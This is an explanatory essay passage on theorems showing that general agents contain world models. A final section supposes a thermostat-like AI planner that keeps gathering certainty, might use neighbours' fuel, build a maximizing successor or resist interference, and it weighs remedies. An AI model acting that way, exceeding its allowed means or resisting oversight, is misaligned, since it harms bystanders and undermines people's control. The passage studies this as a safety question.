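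For almost all such tasks, the experimenter can use the system's decisions alone to work out the full causal model of everything that influences the utility. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as when a variable affects the spread of the utility but not its average. If the system falls slightly short of the best expected utility, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak influences may go undetected. Conversely, a causal model is enough to find good decisions after any such alteration.

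The proof looks for the point at which the best decision changes. Suppose a caretaker decides each evening whether to heat a building overnight. Heating is worth 4 points more than not heating if there is a frost, and 1 point less if there isn't. An experimenter wants to know p, the probability of frost under a clear sky, but sees only the caretaker's decisions. The experimenter arranges the following mixture and tells the caretaker about it. With probability q the sky will be clear and the weather will take its course, and with probability 1 − q there will certainly be no frost. The expected advantage of heating is

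q(4p − (1 − p)) − (1 − q) = 5pq − 1.

An optimal caretaker therefore starts to heat the building when q passes 1/(5p). If this happens at q = 0.5, then p = 0.4. The experimenter repeats the procedure with a cloudy sky. If the caretaker now waits until q = 0.8, the probability of frost under clouds is 0.25. The experimenter can thus infer from the caretaker's choices that the sky influences frost, without being told the probability of frost or its causes.

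Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. They measured how the error in the recovered models varied with how far the decisions were allowed to fall short of optimal, and compared this error with that of random guesses.

The theorem assumes that a system's actions don't change what it measures, so it does not apply to thermostats, whose heaters change the room they measure, or to most other control tasks. Richens and Everitt expect that it could be extended to such tasks, since the assumption serves mainly to simplify the proof. The robustness requirement is more restrictive, because the system has to cope with changes to every variable in its environment, and the self-correcting machines cope only with a change in their heater.

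### Recovering a model from success at many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study systems whose actions do change the environment. They consider success at many goals in one environment, not at one goal in many. Their assumptions are as follows:

- The environment has finitely many states and can get from any of them to any other. The system always sees the current state and has at least two actions, and the probabilities of moving between states never change.
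- The system takes a goal as input and chooses its actions without randomness.
- A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. Each sub-goal requires certain states or actions now, at the next step or eventually. The goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.
- For every goal up to depth n, the system's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

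For example, a goal of depth 3 might require a robot to clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger.

Let P be the true probability that a given action leads from one given state to another. The theorem states that the system's policy determines an estimate of P whose error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.8, n is 101 and the system is optimal (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.057. If the system reaches only half the best possible success rate (δ = 0.5), the limit rises to 0.08. Greater depth can make up for poor performance, because the error approaches zero as n grows for any δ below 1. But estimates for rare events may still be poor. If P is 0.01 and n is 101, even an optimal system's estimate can be off by 0.014, which is more than the probability itself.

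To extract the estimate, an experimenter gives the system goals that make it commit in advance to one of two outcomes. Suppose that heating a cold room for one step makes it comfortable with an unknown probability p, and that the system can cool the room again after each attempt. The experimenter asks the system either to heat first and then have at most r of the next ten attempts succeed, or to cool first and then have more than r succeed. The system cannot influence how many attempts succeed, so a good system's first action shows which alternative is more probable.

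If p is 0.8, an optimal system cools first for every r up to 7 and heats first from r = 8 onward. The probability of at most seven successes is 0.32, and that of at most eight is 0.62. From a switch at 8, the experimenter can infer that p is between about 0.74 and 0.84. With 100 attempts and a switch at 80, the range narrows to between about 0.794 and 0.804. A suboptimal system may switch too early or too late, so the experimenter can estimate p less precisely from its choices.

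Richens and colleagues randomly generated an environment with 20 states and five actions, then trained agents on increasingly long records of random behavior in it. Agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals with an average shortfall of no more than 4 percent, and the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth they could handle. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the environment with a low average error, so good average performance may be enough in practice.

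*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to systems that choose at random and to environments they can only partly observe. A system that randomized enough to hide its knowledge would succeed too rarely. Suppose two alternatives succeed with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the system must reach at least 90 percent of the best possible success rate. It must then choose the better alternative at least 87 percent of the time, so an experimenter can still identify its preference. When the two alternatives are almost equally likely to succeed, the system can choose freely, and the estimate is less precise. Cifuentes also shows that success at a smaller class of goals, each offering only two sequences, is sufficient.

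An ordinary thermostat is not general enough for the theorem to apply, because its dial accepts many targets but not instructions such as "warm the room, then cool it, then warm it again". The theorem also doesn't require a system that looks only one step ahead to have a model. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can infer any useful limits on the environment's probabilities from the policy of a system that is optimal only for goals about the next step. The search machine looks only one step ahead but has a model anyway, because its designer chose to compute the output with one.

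A system could achieve every goal in a normally wired room and still fail in the reversed room if it went on assuming normal wiring after the electrician's visit. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in an old one. A system only needs to know what tends to follow each action to achieve new goals, but to adapt to changes it may also have to know which of two correlated variables causes the other.

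### Recovered from the policy or represented inside?

According to its title, the 2025 paper by Richens and colleagues shows that general agents contain world models. Their proof establishes that an agent's policy determines a world model, but they state that it does not show what the agent uses the model for, such as planning. They also argue that a capable system must encode the model in its internal activity, because that activity determines the policy. This follows if "encode" means only that someone could compute the model from that activity.

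Yet an observer can recover a model even from the rule machine. Suppose the observer assumes that the machine minimizes (x + ku)² + u² but doesn't know k. At x = 1 the machine outputs −0.5. This is the best output only if k = 1, so the observer can conclude that one unit of output warms the room by one degree. But the machine contains only the formula −x/2, no part of which stands for the heater's strength. If someone changes the formula to −0.4x, the new rule is best for a heater twice as strong, for a heater half as strong, and for the original heater if effort is weighted one and a half times as heavily.

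A represented target is a state that someone can change without changing the rest of the mechanism, and a similar condition is reasonable for a represented model. An experimenter should be able to alter something inside the system so that the system acts, for all its goals, as if the world worked differently. The prediction x + u in the search machine meets this condition, because changing it to x − u prepares the machine for a reversed heater whatever its setpoint. A lookup table of the best action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem but fail this condition, because its entries would have to be changed separately.

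The table is a weaker objection to claims about real systems, because it would be far too large to build. With 20 states and five actions, there are 100 state-action pairs, and a sub-goal can specify any set of them. This gives 2^100 sets, or about 10^30, without counting sequences of sub-goals.

The proof, however, needs success at only a small set of n goals. A system could handle the bets about the cold room by storing a single number, 8, as the point at which to switch. This number is a rough estimate of p, 8 successes in 10. The most compact way to pass such tests may therefore be to store the probabilities in a simple code. This makes it likely that a compact system represents a model, but doesn't prove that it does.

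Direct evidence has to come from changing things inside a system. Richens and Everitt discuss a language model trained by other researchers to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Those researchers found a representation of the board in the model's internal activity. When they altered this representation, the predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike any in the training data. This meets the condition for a represented state of the board. A world model in the sense of the 2025 theorem also has to predict the effects of actions. The plans that researchers altered in the Sokoban agent presumably required such predictions.

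The term "world model" adds to the difficulty. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that it still has no settled meaning and covers everything from learned simulators to systems that generate future observations and actions together. According to Zhu, a single system trained to fill in missing parts of a sequence can both predict and act without a separate model. An experimenter might not find a self-contained model in such a system, even though changing its predictions would also change its actions.

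The recovered model avoids the triviality of utility functions, which arises because an observer can attribute some set of beliefs and goals even to a system that acts at random. The 2025 theorem requires an agent to succeed in its actual environment and recovers that environment's real probabilities. It is therefore much stronger than Conant and Ashby's theorem, under which a constant response could count as a model.

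### A planner with a setpoint goal

A regulator that became general enough might stop behaving like a regulator. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI told to make exactly one million paperclips, a seemingly safer goal than making as many as possible, could never be completely certain that it had succeeded, since its memory or senses might be wrong. It would therefore expect more utility from checking again than from stopping. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives the example of an agent that wants only ten paperclips but can always do better by becoming more certain that there are ten.

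A thermostat with broad enough abilities would have the same problem. Suppose a planner can buy its own fuel, like Dennett's improved thermostat, and its utility is 1 if the room is at 20 degrees tomorrow morning and 0 otherwise. The thermometer shows 20, and the planner's model gives a probability of 0.99 that the reading is correct and the room will stay at 20. Doing nothing therefore has an expected utility of 0.99. If the planner can correct any error it finds, an independent check that catches 99 out of 100 errors raises the expected utility to 0.9999, and a second such check raises it to 0.999999. The gain per check falls from 0.0099 to 0.000099 and keeps shrinking with further checks, but never reaches zero.

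The search machine stops at its setpoint because it considers only heater outputs, treats the thermometer reading as correct, and has an objective that penalizes effort. The planner can choose from more actions, its model includes the possibility that thermometers fail, and its objective doesn't penalize effort. The best value of that objective is a probability of 1, which no action can attain, so the objective is open-ended even though the target temperature is fixed.

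This argument shows that doing nothing may never be the planner's best option, but not that the best option is drastic. If entering the room for the second check has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disturbing the temperature, the check does more harm than good, and the planner would have to find a safer one or stop. The conclusion that the planner would gather resources or resist interference also requires the premise that power is useful for almost any goal, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the use of that premise in leading arguments about AI. The premise is doubtful for a household thermostat, because ten more power stations would hardly make a room more likely to be at 20 degrees. It is more plausible for a goal that has to hold for centuries against people who might want to change it.

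One remedy is to penalize the planner for effort, as the search machine is penalized. If the penalty is 0.001 per check, the first check is worth making and the second is not. But it is hard to decide what counts as effort. A planner penalized only for using its own fuel may use the neighbors' fuel instead. If the penalty covers every effect the planner has on the world, it may outweigh the benefit of even heating the room.

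Another remedy is satisficing, which means accepting any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. With a threshold of 0.95, the planner can accept doing nothing, which gives a probability of 0.99. But it can also accept a plan to fill the house with thermometers, or to build a second machine that maximizes the probability. The threshold allows modest plans without favoring them, so the result depends on the order in which the planner considers its options. And if the planner's best plan offers only 0.9, the rule has no condition for when to stop trying.

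Widening the target doesn't remove the problem either. The room is more likely to be between 19 and 21 degrees than at exactly 20, but the planner still can't be certain that it is within that range.

A designer can also limit the planner's options, for instance to heater outputs for the next step or to plans that a human caretaker would ordinarily consider. This is the most dependable way to make the planner behave like a regulator, but it makes it less general. A planner that can choose only heater outputs will not fill the house with thermometers, but it cannot call an electrician when the heater breaks.
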